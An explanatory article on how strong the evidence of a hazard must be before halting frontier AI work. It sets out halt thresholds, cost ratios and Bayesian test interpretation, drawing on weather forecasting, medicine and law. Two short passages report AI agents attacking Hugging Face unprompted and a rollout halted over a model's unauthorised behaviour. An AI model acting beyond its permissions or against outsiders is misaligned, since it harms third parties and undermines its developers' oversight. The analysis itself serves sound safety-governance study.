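# When to Halt AI Work: Decision Thresholds for Hazards That Cannot Be Undone

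## What is being decided when AI work is halted?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, several times stopped or postponed work on new models because they wanted better safeguards first. A halt is a decision to stop or hold back a training run, an internal use of a model or a release, either temporarily or permanently. Whoever makes this decision has incomplete evidence, because the feared harm has not happened and the test results can be interpreted in more than one way. Each week of delay also costs money and lets competitors gain ground, but a developer who waits for proof may get it only when the harm occurs. How strong the evidence must be before a halt makes sense is a question for decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

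A halt is a much smaller step than ending AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping or pausing the whole field "both infeasible and undesirable" and announced that his company had delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. He avoids the word "halt" for such measures, but the run still does not take place during those weeks, which is enough to raise the question of what evidence justifies the delay.

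### Where a halt can fall

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Training finds these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for use. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results and penalises bad ones.

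A halt before pre-training temporarily prevents the creation of a stronger model. Older models stay in service, and research can continue. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic ran smaller experiments during its delay, which made up for some of the lost time.

By post-training, the model's weights already exist and could be stolen, and a halt does nothing about that. It does stop further improvement and whatever the model does while it learns. The second effect matters because reinforcement learning often lets a model run code and use other software. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) counted such runs among the company's highest-risk work, because they can combine a capable model, tools and network access. Harm can therefore reach outsiders before there is any product. In the summer of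 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, pointed out that nobody had asked them to attack it.

Once a model works, its developers usually start using it themselves. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff may use the model to write the company's software or design experiments for its successor, often with fewer restrictions than customers would face. Companies keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and an internal system may have permission to change code or launch training runs. A halt at this stage withdraws the model from staff, either entirely or for certain tasks. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, described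 in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, is a partial halt, during which the company does not use a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to improve the abilities of later ones.

How much a halt can achieve depends greatly on how a company releases a model to outsiders. The company may keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through a website or an interface for other programs. It can then log and limit what people do, and switch the model off. Or it may publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". A halt before publication works as well as any other, but the company cannot halt use of the model afterwards, because open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released", according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

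Customers generally get a new model after its developer has begun using it internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal use, predicts that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists several models that appear to have been used this way, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A developer that halts only the release leaves the model running internally, where it has the widest permissions. A report that a company has paused work is therefore of little use unless it specifies which work. The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that the company's pause in the autumn of 2026 covered both reinforcement learning and the internal running of its frontier models. OpenAI's two-week pause in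 August had covered only reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, though its largest planned run also stayed on hold.

### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose the hazard (the dangerous ability or behaviour the developer fears) is either present in the model or absent, and the developer either halts or continues. That gives four outcomes.

| | Hazard present | Hazard absent |
|---|---|---|
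| **Halt** | The halt prevents some or all of the harm, at the price of a delay | **False halt**: the delay costs as much and prevents nothing |
| **Continue** | **Missed halt**: the harm follows | The work goes on and its benefits arrive on time |

Statisticians call these two errors type 1, a false alarm, and type 2, a miss. They also arise outside AI and the courtroom, and the legal scholar Louis Kaplow observes that people set burdens of proof for medical treatment and, inside companies, for product launches. A developer could avoid every missed halt by never building anything, and every false halt by never stopping. With a given set of tests, any policy between these extremes can reduce one type of error only by allowing more of the other. The *International AI Safety Report* says governments face the same tradeoff, which it calls the "evidence dilemma", because those who act early may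 impose useless or harmful rules and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

In a false halt, the developer loses revenue and ground to rivals, and the public waits longer for whatever good the model would have done. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Shareholders carry much of the loss from a false halt, while a missed halt may hurt people who never had any dealings with the company, so a developer that counts only its own losses will fill in the table differently from a government.

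It is hard to judge in hindsight whether a halt was needed. When people fail to halt in time, they can see the harm that follows, but when they do halt, no harm occurs whether or not the hazard was real. Unless further tests settle the matter, they may never learn which it was. A series of halts with no harm afterward could mean that every halt was needless or that every halt worked.

### Weighing outcomes by their chances

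The usual way to choose between options with uncertain results is to compare their expected values. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

A household is leaving for a week in January and is deciding whether to have its water pipes drained. Draining costs $60 and guarantees that the pipes won't freeze and burst, which would cost $4,000 to repair. If the chance of a burst is 5%, leaving the pipes full has an expected cost of 0.05 × $4,000 = $200, so the household should drain them. If the chance is 1%, the expected cost falls to $40, and the household should leave them full. The threshold is 1.5%, where both options have an expected cost of $60.

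The household that drains its pipes at a 5% risk will turn out to have wasted $60 in 19 winters out of 20, but that doesn't mean it judged badly. When one kind of error does far more harm than the other, a sound policy can produce mostly false alarms. Judging the policy requires weighing those false alarms against the damage it prevents in the rare case when the hazard is real.

The 1.5% in this example corresponds to the halt threshold in AI work, which is the hazard probability above which halting has the better expected outcome.

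### Evidence standards as probabilities

Companies and officials rarely name a percentage. They speak of "credible evidence", or of a danger that is "more likely than not" or that they "cannot rule out". Each phrase still implies a probability at which they would act. Every test report a developer might receive could be ranked by how probable it would make the hazard seem to the developer. A developer that applies its standard consistently would continue after reports below some point in the ranking and halt after reports above it. The probability at that point is the developer's working threshold, even if nobody has written it down.

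Lawyers have long argued over this translation. The ordinary standard in American civil cases is the "preponderance of the evidence", which *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, translates as a probability above 50%; "clear and convincing" evidence means substantially more. But *Civil liability and the 50%+ standard of proof* cites a survey of model jury instructions in which 21 of 47 jurisdictions explained the civil standard as a 50% threshold, while 17 used neutral wording such as "greater weight of evidence".

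Some scholars reject the use of a percentage. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, disputed that the civil standard is an absolute threshold of 0.5. Under the theory of "relative plausibility", which Allen and Pardo defend, jurors compare the two sides' explanations. These may be better accounts of how juries decide, since neither side's story need be true. The objection is much weaker for a halt, because the hazard must be either present or absent, so comparing the two possibilities gives a probability. Someone who thinks the hazard is three times as likely to be present as absent gives it a probability of 75%.

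The closest legal analogy to halting AI work is detention before trial, which also rests on a prediction of harm. But the law sets no probability threshold that a halt decision could use. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* cites work by the legal scholar Mayson, who asked what probability of future crime would justify detaining a person and found no agreed answer.

The probability of danger at which a developer halts depends heavily on whether it requires evidence of danger or evidence of safety. A developer that continues unless it is 95% sure of danger halts when the probability of danger reaches 95%, while one that halts unless it is 95% sure of safety does so once that probability exceeds 5%. Both could truthfully tell the public that they insist on strong evidence.

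OpenAI has a cautious rule for its own training and testing. When its monitoring system raises a top-priority alert, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This threshold is low, but it covers only pausing a single activity, not deciding what happens to the model.

"Cannot be ruled out" is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it sets the threshold at zero, and a developer that followed it would never release anything, because no test excludes a danger completely. In practice the phrase means some small, unstated probability, which one reader may take to be 1% and another 20%. It also does not determine what a developer should do. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, several developers could not rule out in 2025 that their new models might help novices make biological or chemical weapons,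 and they released the models with additional safeguards.

It also matters which event the probability refers to. Suppose a disaster requires both that a model can give dangerous help and that its safeguards fail, and that each has a probability of 0.7. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) uses this arithmetic in discussing trials, and argues that it causes no problem there because the law asks only that each claim meet the standard separately. It does cause a problem when deciding whether to halt AI work, because the harm needs both conditions. A developer who found each of them "more likely than not" and looked no further would overestimate the danger.

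The same paper points out that probability theory can describe the consequences of a standard but cannot explain why the standard is set where it is, just as it gives the odds of a hand in blackjack without explaining why 21 is the score that counts. This applies unchanged to halting AI work, where setting the threshold also requires knowing how bad each of the two errors would be.

### A finished model and a doubtful test

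A developer has finished a model and plans to offer it to customers through its own servers. In a late test, volunteers without laboratory training worked through harmless exercises that resemble steps in making a biological weapon. Those who had the model's help did somewhat better than those who had only the internet. The groups were small, so the difference could be luck, and the developer's specialists disagree about whether it would matter in a real laboratory. The developer can release the model now, or pause for three months to run a larger test and strengthen the safeguards.

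The case is invented but plausible. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. They were worried about unauthorised behaviour by the model, not weapons.

In the invented case, the hazard is that the model gives a novice real help towards a weapon. A false halt means the larger test finds nothing and the developer has lost a quarter's sales, and possibly its lead. In an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, Amodei calls even six weeks "substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A missed halt means the model is released and, sooner or later, someone uses it to kill. Real developers have intermediate options, such as release to a few vetted customers, and real hazards come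 in degrees. For now, the example uses two options and a yes-or-no hazard to keep the arithmetic short.

The three months are useful only if the developer uses them. Amodei recalls that early proposals for a slowdown were met with the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Here, the developer could run the larger test and build the stronger safeguards. Because the weights stay on its servers, it could instead release the model now and withdraw it if bad news came. Withdrawal would stop further use, but it would not take back what the model had already told people.

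## How probable must a hazard be before halting is the better choice?

The developer with the doubtful test can go wrong in two ways, and its halt threshold depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Let p be the probability that the hazard is present, which makes 1 − p the probability that it is absent. Halting is a mistake only if the hazard is absent, so a developer that halts has an expected loss from error of (1 − p) times the cost of a false halt. Continuing is a mistake only if the hazard is present, so a developer that continues has an expected loss from error of p times the cost of a missed halt. Halting is the better choice when

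p × (cost of a missed halt) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false halt)

Now divide both sides by the cost of a false halt. The left side becomes p × R, where R is the cost ratio, the cost of a missed halt divided by the cost of a false halt. The right side becomes 1 − p. Adding p to both sides gives p × (1 + R) > 1, and therefore

halt threshold = 1 / (1 + R)

The cost of an error here is how much worse the outcome is than it would have been under the other choice. A household that wrongly leaves its water pipes full pays $4,000 for the repair but saves the $60 it would have spent on draining them, so it is $3,940 worse off. The cost ratio is 3,940 / 60, or about 66, and the formula gives the same 1.5% as before.

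| Cost ratio | Halt threshold | False halts per needed halt, in cases exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 9 | 10% | 9 |
| 99 | 1% | 99 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 999 |

"More likely than not" is the right standard only in the top row, where the two errors are equally bad. If a missed halt is 99 times as bad as a false one, a developer using this standard will still continue when the probability of the hazard is 30%. Measured in false halts, the expected loss is 0.3 × 99 = 29.7 from continuing and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from halting.

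The same formula can also give thresholds above 50%. Suppose a company suspects that its new programming assistant has a subtle problem that would cost customers $50 million to fix after release. Delaying the release until engineers have dealt with the problem would cost $40 million, whether or not the problem exists. A false halt costs $40 million and a missed halt costs $10 million (the $50 million of repairs less the $40 million saved). The cost ratio is one quarter and the threshold is 80%, so the company should release the product unless the problem is at least that likely to exist.

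### When a halt prevents only part of the harm

A halt may do less than its supporters hope. Thieves may already have copied the model weights, or a rival may release a model with the same dangerous ability a month later. Halt effectiveness, e, is the share of the expected harm that a halt prevents if the hazard is real. Let c be the cost of the halt, which the developer pays in any case, and L the loss to expect if the hazard is present and work continues. Continuing then has an expected cost of pL. Halting has an expected cost of c + p(1 − e)L, because part of the harm still gets through. Halting is cheaper when peL is greater than c, so

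halt threshold = c / (eL)

This is the earlier rule with the losses written out. A false halt loses c and a missed halt loses eL − c, so 1 / (1 + R) again equals c / (eL). With c = 1 and L = 100, the threshold varies with effectiveness as follows.

| Halt effectiveness | Harm prevented if the hazard is real | Halt threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 2 | 50% |
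| 0.0125 | 1.25 | 80% |
| below 0.01 | less than 1 | none |

Two people can agree that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous and on how bad the harm would be, yet disagree about halting because one thinks a halt would prevent all of the harm and the other thinks it would prevent a tenth of it. To settle this, they need to know what rivals would do and what the developer would achieve in the time gained, since more evidence about the model won't help.

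In the bottom row, halting is wrong even if the hazard is certain, because it causes a loss of 1 and prevents a loss of less than 1. The hazard may still be serious, but the developer needs a different remedy.

A good partial measure can justify acting at a lower probability of harm, but it also raises the probability needed to justify a full halt. In the invented biological weapons case, suppose the developer could release the model only to vetted customers, at a loss of 0.2, and that this would prevent 80% of the harm. The limited release is worthwhile once the probability passes 0.2 / 80, or 0.25%. A full halt adds a loss of 0.8 and prevents the remaining 20 units of harm, so it is better than the limited release only above 0.8 / 20, or 4%. If limited release were not an option, the threshold for a full halt would be 1%.

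L should also account for the chance that a hazard never causes harm. People may never ask a dangerous model for help with a weapon, and those who do may fail. If a hazard that is present has a 2% chance of leading to an attack that does $1 trillion of damage, L is $20 billion. A pause that costs $200 million and prevents all of this harm then has a threshold of 1%. Because L already includes the 2%, multiplying p by it again would make the danger look fifty times smaller than it is.

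### Weather forecasts and the cost of protection

Meteorologists worked out this arithmetic long before anyone applied it to AI. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström. A user of forecasts can pay C to protect against bad weather, or do nothing and lose L if it comes. If the forecast probability is q, doing nothing costs qL on average, so the user should pay for protection when q is greater than C/L, the cost-loss ratio. J. C. Thompson and Glenn Brier set out the rule in a 1955 paper that Glahn (2004), a former colleague of theirs, calls a landmark.

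Researchers have found low ratios in practice. Richardson lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners (from a 1977 paper by Allan Murphy), 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. An orchard owner with a ratio of 0.02 should protect the crop even when the chance of damaging weather is just above 2%, and will usually find afterwards that the protection was unnecessary.

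A record of past forecasts gives an idea of what a 50% standard costs such people. *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting* (Thompson, 1972) tabulated 915 forecasts of rain or snow in Seattle, each made 36 hours ahead, with what then happened. A builder who loses $1,000 if rain catches the site uncovered, and can cover it for $200, has a cost-loss ratio of 0.2.

| Builder's policy | Needless coverings | Times caught out | Total cost |
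|---|---|---|---|
| Cover when the forecast is above 50% | 63 | 157 | $200,000 |
| Cover when the forecast is above 20% | 216 | 61 | $153,800 |
| Always cover | 606 | 0 | $183,000 |

The builder who covers the site only when rain is more likely than not has the fewest false alarms but spends the most. Covering the site every time would cost less.

Thompson also saw that a forecast without a probability still implies a threshold. He assumed that a forecaster who announces only rain or no rain names whichever is more likely, so everyone who acts on the announcement is using a 50% threshold. That threshold suits a user whose protection costs half as much as the loss it would prevent. Carter (1972) made the same assumption in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* to compare plain forecasts with probability forecasts. A safety team that reports only "dangerous"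 or "not dangerous" also implies a threshold. Whoever wrote the report has already chosen a ratio of cost to loss for the executives who read it, perhaps without noticing.

The weather literature also has a counterpart to halt effectiveness. When protection works only in part, Richardson sets the threshold by dividing the cost of protection by the protectable loss, the part that protection can prevent. In Thompson's survey of American businesses and farms, weather cost $12.7 billion a year, of which adequate warnings could have prevented $5.3 billion. With these figures, dividing by the total loss would set the threshold at less than half its proper level.

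A high threshold also has some support. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* studies forecasters who can warn the public but cannot make people act. False alarms teach people to ignore warnings. In the paper's simplest model, the fraction of people who respond to a warning equals the probability at which forecasters issue one, so only a fifth of the public responds to warnings issued at 20%. When protection costs very little compared with the loss, the best threshold in this model is about 58%, although the ordinary cost-loss rule would put it near zero. Britain's weather service used 60% for its early warnings.

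This result doesn't apply directly to a developer that stops its own training run, because the developer doesn't depend on anyone else's compliance. It does apply to a safety team that can only recommend halts to its managers, or to a government that can only request them. The model's exact figure depends on a convenient assumption about how people respond, but the mechanism is familiar enough, and it gives those who can only advise a reason to save their warnings for cases with stronger evidence.

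### Treating a patient who may be ill

Doctors often have to choose a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. In 1975 two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, derived a threshold for this choice. The benefit, B, is how much treatment improves the health of a patient who has the disease, after allowing for side effects and treatment that works poorly. The harm, H, is how much treatment worsens the health of a patient who doesn't have the disease. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H). If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 20%.

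Often the doctor can also order a test first. For this case, Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) replaces the one threshold with two. Below the "testing" threshold, the disease is so unlikely that the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, because the test would not change the decision often enough to justify its risks. The doctor should test only when the probability of disease is between the two thresholds, and the gap between them depends on how reliable and how risky the test is.

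The hypothetical developer also has three options for its larger test, depending on how probable the hazard is. It should skip the test and proceed if the hazard is too improbable to justify the delay, run the test if the probability is somewhat higher, and skip the test to put all its effort into the safeguards if the hazard is probable enough.

Medicine also has a version of halt effectiveness, which is the share of bad events that a treatment prevents. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues start from the "number needed to treat", the number of patients a doctor must treat to prevent one bad event such as a stroke. Doctors and patients decide how large that number may be before treatment stops being worthwhile. The lowest risk at which treatment makes sense is then 1 divided by the product of that maximum and the share of events that the treatment prevents. If people would accept treating 50 patients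 to prevent one stroke, and a drug prevents a quarter of strokes, treatment is justified for patients whose risk is above 1 / (50 × 0.25), or 8%. A drug that prevented every stroke would be justified above 2%. The formula is equivalent to c / (eL), with 50 corresponding to L/c and the quarter to e.

Sinclair and colleagues add that a calculation that includes money needs a price for each prevented event and each side effect. A developer weighing lost revenue against lost lives also has to set these prices, even if it doesn't state them.

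### Why criminal courts set the bar so high

The legal scholar John Kaplan applied decision theory to jury verdicts in 1968. Ligertwood's *The Uncertainty of Proof* sets out Kaplan's derivation, which has the same form as the rule for halts. Let Di be the harm of convicting an innocent person and Dg the harm of acquitting a guilty one. A jury should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 / (1 + Dg/Di). If convicting the innocent is ten times worse, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. The ratio of ten comes from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent suffer. A British law reform committee later said that convicting the guilty is just as much in the public interest as acquitting the innocent. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold drops to 50%, close to the civil standard.

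The criminal standard of proof is high because convicting an innocent person is considered worse than acquitting a guilty one. With dangerous AI models, failing to act is usually the worse error, so the threshold for halting should be low. If a missed halt is ten times worse than a false one, the developer should halt when the probability of the hazard exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Someone who asks for proof beyond reasonable doubt before a halt is in effect treating a needless delay as much worse than a missed halt. That can be correct, as with the faulty programming assistant, but it needs an argument about how bad each error would be.

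Courts do not let the criminal standard of proof vary with the consequences of each verdict, and an example from Ligertwood shows why applying Kaplan's formula literally would be alarming. In the example, a district has had a wave of burglaries, and the accused has a bad record, no job and no family to support. A jury might decide that acquitting him if he is guilty would be very harmful and convicting him if he is innocent only slightly harmful, and then convict on weak evidence. The law forbids this because a criminal trial holds the accused responsible for something he has already done. The objection mostly does not apply to a halt, which is meant to prevent future harm and assigns no blame, so a developer can reasonably set a much higher threshold for bugs than for weapons.

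Some courts have allowed the standard of proof to vary in civil cases. In the Australian divorce case *Briginshaw v. Briginshaw* (1938), Justice Dixon wrote that the seriousness of a finding's consequences must affect whether the evidence is good enough to support it. But Ligertwood notes that judges must still ignore some consequences, such as whether the defendant in a road accident case has insurance, although this largely determines who pays. Legal scholars have said less about why the standards are set where they are. Kaplow remarks in *Burden of Proof* that many evidence textbooks explain this barely or not at all.

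Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics*, rejected this approach for trials. He argued that its proponents had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematical methods, and that these methods conflict too deeply with the other values of a trial to allow their general use. The second objection applies less to an AI company's safety review, because it rests on a trial's role as a public institution with duties to the accused, and a safety review has no defendant. His doubts about usefulness are harder to dismiss, because developers, like jurors, cannot directly measure the probability they have to judge.

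Kaplan did not want judges to give juries a numerical threshold. According to the course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, his reasons included that stating a figure such as 99.5% announces an acceptable rate of error, and that the right figure differs from crime to crime. The first reason also applies to a company deciding whether to publish a threshold, because by publishing 1% it would tell the public that it is prepared to run a risk of 0.9%. The notes also list the objection that a court cannot find someone partly liable in proportion to the probability of guilt. This objection has much less weight outside the courtroom, because a developer can often do something similar by limiting who may use a model or what it may do.

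### Where a halt differs from these cases

Richardson's rule assumes that forecasts are reliable, so that events given a 20% probability happen a fifth of the time. Weather services can check their forecasts against what happened and correct any bias they find. Thompson's Seattle figures contain such a bias. When the stated chance was above zero but no higher than 10%, rain or snow came in 30 of 185 cases, or 16%. A builder with a cost-loss ratio of 0.12 would have lost money by leaving the site open on all those occasions. AI developers have no comparable record, because they have built few models with the feared abilities and have seldom learned afterwards whether the hazard was real. A specialist who puts the danger at 5% may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and developers have no past cases against which to check the estimate. Medicine has better evidence, since clinical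 trials measure both how often an event occurs and how much a drug reduces it.

The losses also fall partly on people outside the company that decides whether to halt. An orchard owner pays for the protection and owns the crop, so one person bears both C and L. An AI company that counts only its own losses can have a far higher threshold than society's. Suppose, with c = 1, L = 100 and a fully effective halt, that the company would bear only 5 of the 100 through lawsuits and lost business. Its threshold is then 1/5, or 20%, while society's is 1%. If the public also loses 2 by waiting for the model's benefits, society's threshold rises to 3%, still far below the company's. Only outside pressure or the company's own conscience will bring its threshold into line with society's.

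Carter describes the cost-loss rule as the best long-run rule for people who make the same decision repeatedly. The builder in Seattle can absorb a soaking because there will be hundreds of other days. A user who might be ruined by a run of losses has reason to protect at a lower probability, and Thompson calculated how much lower for people with limited capital. In the Seattle example, a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.4 would protect from about 25% upwards. Richardson reaches a similar result by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person deciding. Someone averse to risk will protect at a lower probability than C/L. A developer deciding about a possible catastrophe cannot average the result over many decisions. It can still compare expected outcomes for a single decision, but L must already include the full weight of the catastrophe.

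Richardson adds the condition that the consequences must not change with time. A road crew decides each night whether to grit the roads, and the costs are the same each time. A developer that halts can resume next month with better tests, though its rivals will have advanced in the meantime, whereas a developer that publishes its weights cannot undo the decision.

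## How should test results be turned into a decision to halt?

The halt threshold is a probability, but a test of a model produces a score, an alarm or a set of worrying answers. In the hypothetical weapons case, the result was that volunteers who had the model's help performed somewhat better. Before the developer can compare this with a threshold of 1%, it has to work out how much the result should change the probability of the hazard.

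### What a result adds to the probability

Bayes' rule, which goes back to the 18th-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, does this conversion, and it is simplest with odds. The odds of a hazard are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so 2% is the same as odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The developer starts from a prior probability, the one it gave to the hazard before the new evidence arrived. It then needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hazard is present than if it is absent. The rule is

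odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the developer's specialists think that a result like the volunteers' would turn up 30% of the time with a dangerous model and, because small groups differ by luck, 10% of the time with a harmless one. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so a prior probability of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, becomes odds of 3 to 49, which is a probability of 3/52, or about 6%. One specialist might call this result weak evidence and another might say that it triples the odds of a disaster, but both would be describing the same ratio.

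People often misread tests that either raise an alarm or don't, because they confuse how often dangerous models set off the alarm with how often an alarm means danger. Suppose a test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models (its hit rate) and 20% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). If 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, the test raises 16 true alarms and 196 false ones, so an alarm means danger in 16 cases out of 212, or 7.5%, rather than 80%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer faster. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 80/20 = 4, so the odds of danger rise from 1 to 49 to 4 to 49. The likelihood ratio of no alarm is 20/80 = 1/4, which lowers the probability of danger from 2% to about 0.5%.

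The likelihood ratios of several results can be multiplied if their errors are independent. The alarm and the volunteers' result would then give a combined ratio of 4 × 3 = 12 and a probability of about 20%. If both tests used the same exercises, though, one flaw in the exercises could distort both results, and the second result would multiply the odds by much less than three.

The halt rule from the previous section can now be put in terms of evidence. A threshold of 1 / (1 + R) is the same as odds of 1 to R, where R is the cost ratio. The developer should therefore halt when the prior odds times the likelihood ratio come to more than 1/R. Rearranged, this means halting when

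likelihood ratio > prior odds against the hazard / cost ratio

If the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 2% and a missed halt is 99 times as bad as a false one, the developer should halt when the test result is more than 49/99 (about 0.49) times as probable for a dangerous model as for a harmless one. The developer should therefore halt even after a result that points mildly towards safety, and go ahead only if the result is at least about twice as probable for a harmless model as for a dangerous one.

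### Where to set the alarm

Most tests give a score, and someone has to choose the score at which to raise the alarm. Engineers faced this problem with radar and other receivers, where an operator must decide whether a flicker is an aircraft or noise. Signal detection theory began in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan in the 1950s, according to Acoustics Today (2021). Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers there about ideal detectors, and they published *The Theory of Signal Detectability* with W. C. Fox in 1954. Their colleague Spike Tanner applied the ideas to human hearing and sight. David Green and John Swets developed them further, and their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* became the standard account.

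If many harmless models took the same test, their scores would vary and, in the simplest case, form a bell curve. The scores of many dangerous models would form a second bell curve with a higher average. If the curves overlap, some harmless models will score higher than some dangerous ones, so no cut-off can separate the two groups cleanly. The theory's measure of separation is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores around an average. A test with a d′ of 0 cannot distinguish the two groups, while at 4 the curves hardly overlap.

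The cut-off is called the criterion. Lowering it catches more dangerous models and raises more false alarms. A plot of the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion gives a curve, known as the receiver operating characteristic. For a d′ of 1.5, the curve passes through these points, among others:

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 44% |
| 23% | 77% |
| 39% | 89% |

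A better test moves the whole curve up, while a change of criterion only moves the developer along the existing curve. People who complain about a safety test often confuse the two. If a test raises too many false alarms, the developer may need a better test, a different criterion, or neither.

The best criterion follows from the costs. The expected loss from error has two parts, the missed halts and the false halts:

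p × (1 − hit rate) × cost of a missed halt + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false halt

The Michigan group treated the problem as choosing the set of readings on which to raise an alarm. Making the expected loss as small as possible is the same as making

hit rate − W × false-alarm rate

as large as possible, where W is the prior odds against the hazard divided by the cost ratio. Now take the possible scores one at a time. Adding a score to the alarm set raises the hit rate by the probability of that score for a dangerous model, and it raises the false-alarm rate by the probability of the same score for a harmless one. The addition pays exactly when the first probability is more than W times the second, in other words when the likelihood ratio exceeds W. This is the rule that Bayes' rule gave for a single result, so a developer that fixes the best criterion in advance and one that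 updates its probability after each test will halt in the same cases.

### Ten thousand models and one test

Suppose the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 2%, the test has a d′ of 1.5, and the loss is 1 for a false halt and 99 for a missed halt. The alarm should sound whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 0.49. If harmless models score 0 on average, dangerous ones score 1.5, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the alarm should sound for any score above 0.28. Many harmless models score higher than that. The table shows what would happen with 10,000 models, 200 of them dangerous, under this rule and four others.

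| Rule | Dangerous models caught (of 200) | False halts (of 9,800) | Share of halts that were needed | Expected cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never halt | 0 | 0 | – | 1.98 |
| Halt if the hazard is more than 50% probable | 7 | 4 | 62% | 1.92 |
| Halt at a false-alarm rate of 5% | 88 | 490 | 15% | 1.15 |
| Best criterion | 178 | 3,815 | 4% | 0.60 |
| Always halt | 200 | 9,800 | 2% | 0.98 |

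The best criterion has a hit rate of about 89% and a false-alarm rate of about 39%. More than 95% of its halts are needless, but no other criterion for this test has a lower expected loss. A developer that halts only when danger is more likely than not makes mostly necessary halts, but it catches only 7 of 200 dangerous models and does hardly better than a developer that never halts.

The third rule uses the 5% level at which scientists conventionally call a result statistically significant. Here it leads to greater losses than halting every time without looking at the test. A 5% level limits false alarms, but it does not depend on how common the hazard is or how bad a miss would be. A safety report that calls a difference "not significant" may therefore be a poor guide to whether to go ahead.

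A high share of false alarms does not by itself show that a cautious developer has set its threshold badly, just as it does not for the household that drains its pipes. With these costs, the share would be too high only if fewer than 1 halt in 100 were needed. When 4% are needed, the alarms are well worth heeding. Airport security has a similar problem, since very few passengers mean any harm. *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (Scurich, 2022) applied signal detection theory to the selection of low-risk passengers.

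The test in this example is useful because it clears models. Without it, the 2% prior is already above the 1% threshold, so the developer should halt every time, at an expected loss of 0.98. The test clears about 61% of the harmless models, and when it does not flag a model, the probability of the hazard falls to about 0.4%. This reduces the expected loss by 0.38 per model, so the test is worth running only if the loss from running it is less than 0.38 of a false halt. A test that took half as long as the halt it might avoid would probably not be worth running. Pauker and Kassirer made the same point about risky medical tests.

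A better test reduces false alarms but does not eliminate them. At a d′ of 3, the best criterion catches 96% of the dangerous models with a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the expected cost drops to 0.18. Even so, only about one alarm in six is true, because dangerous models are rare. At a d′ of 0.5, the best criterion halts 88% of the harmless models, and its expected cost of 0.96 is barely below that of always halting. A developer with a lot to lose therefore gains little from using poor tests to decide when to halt.

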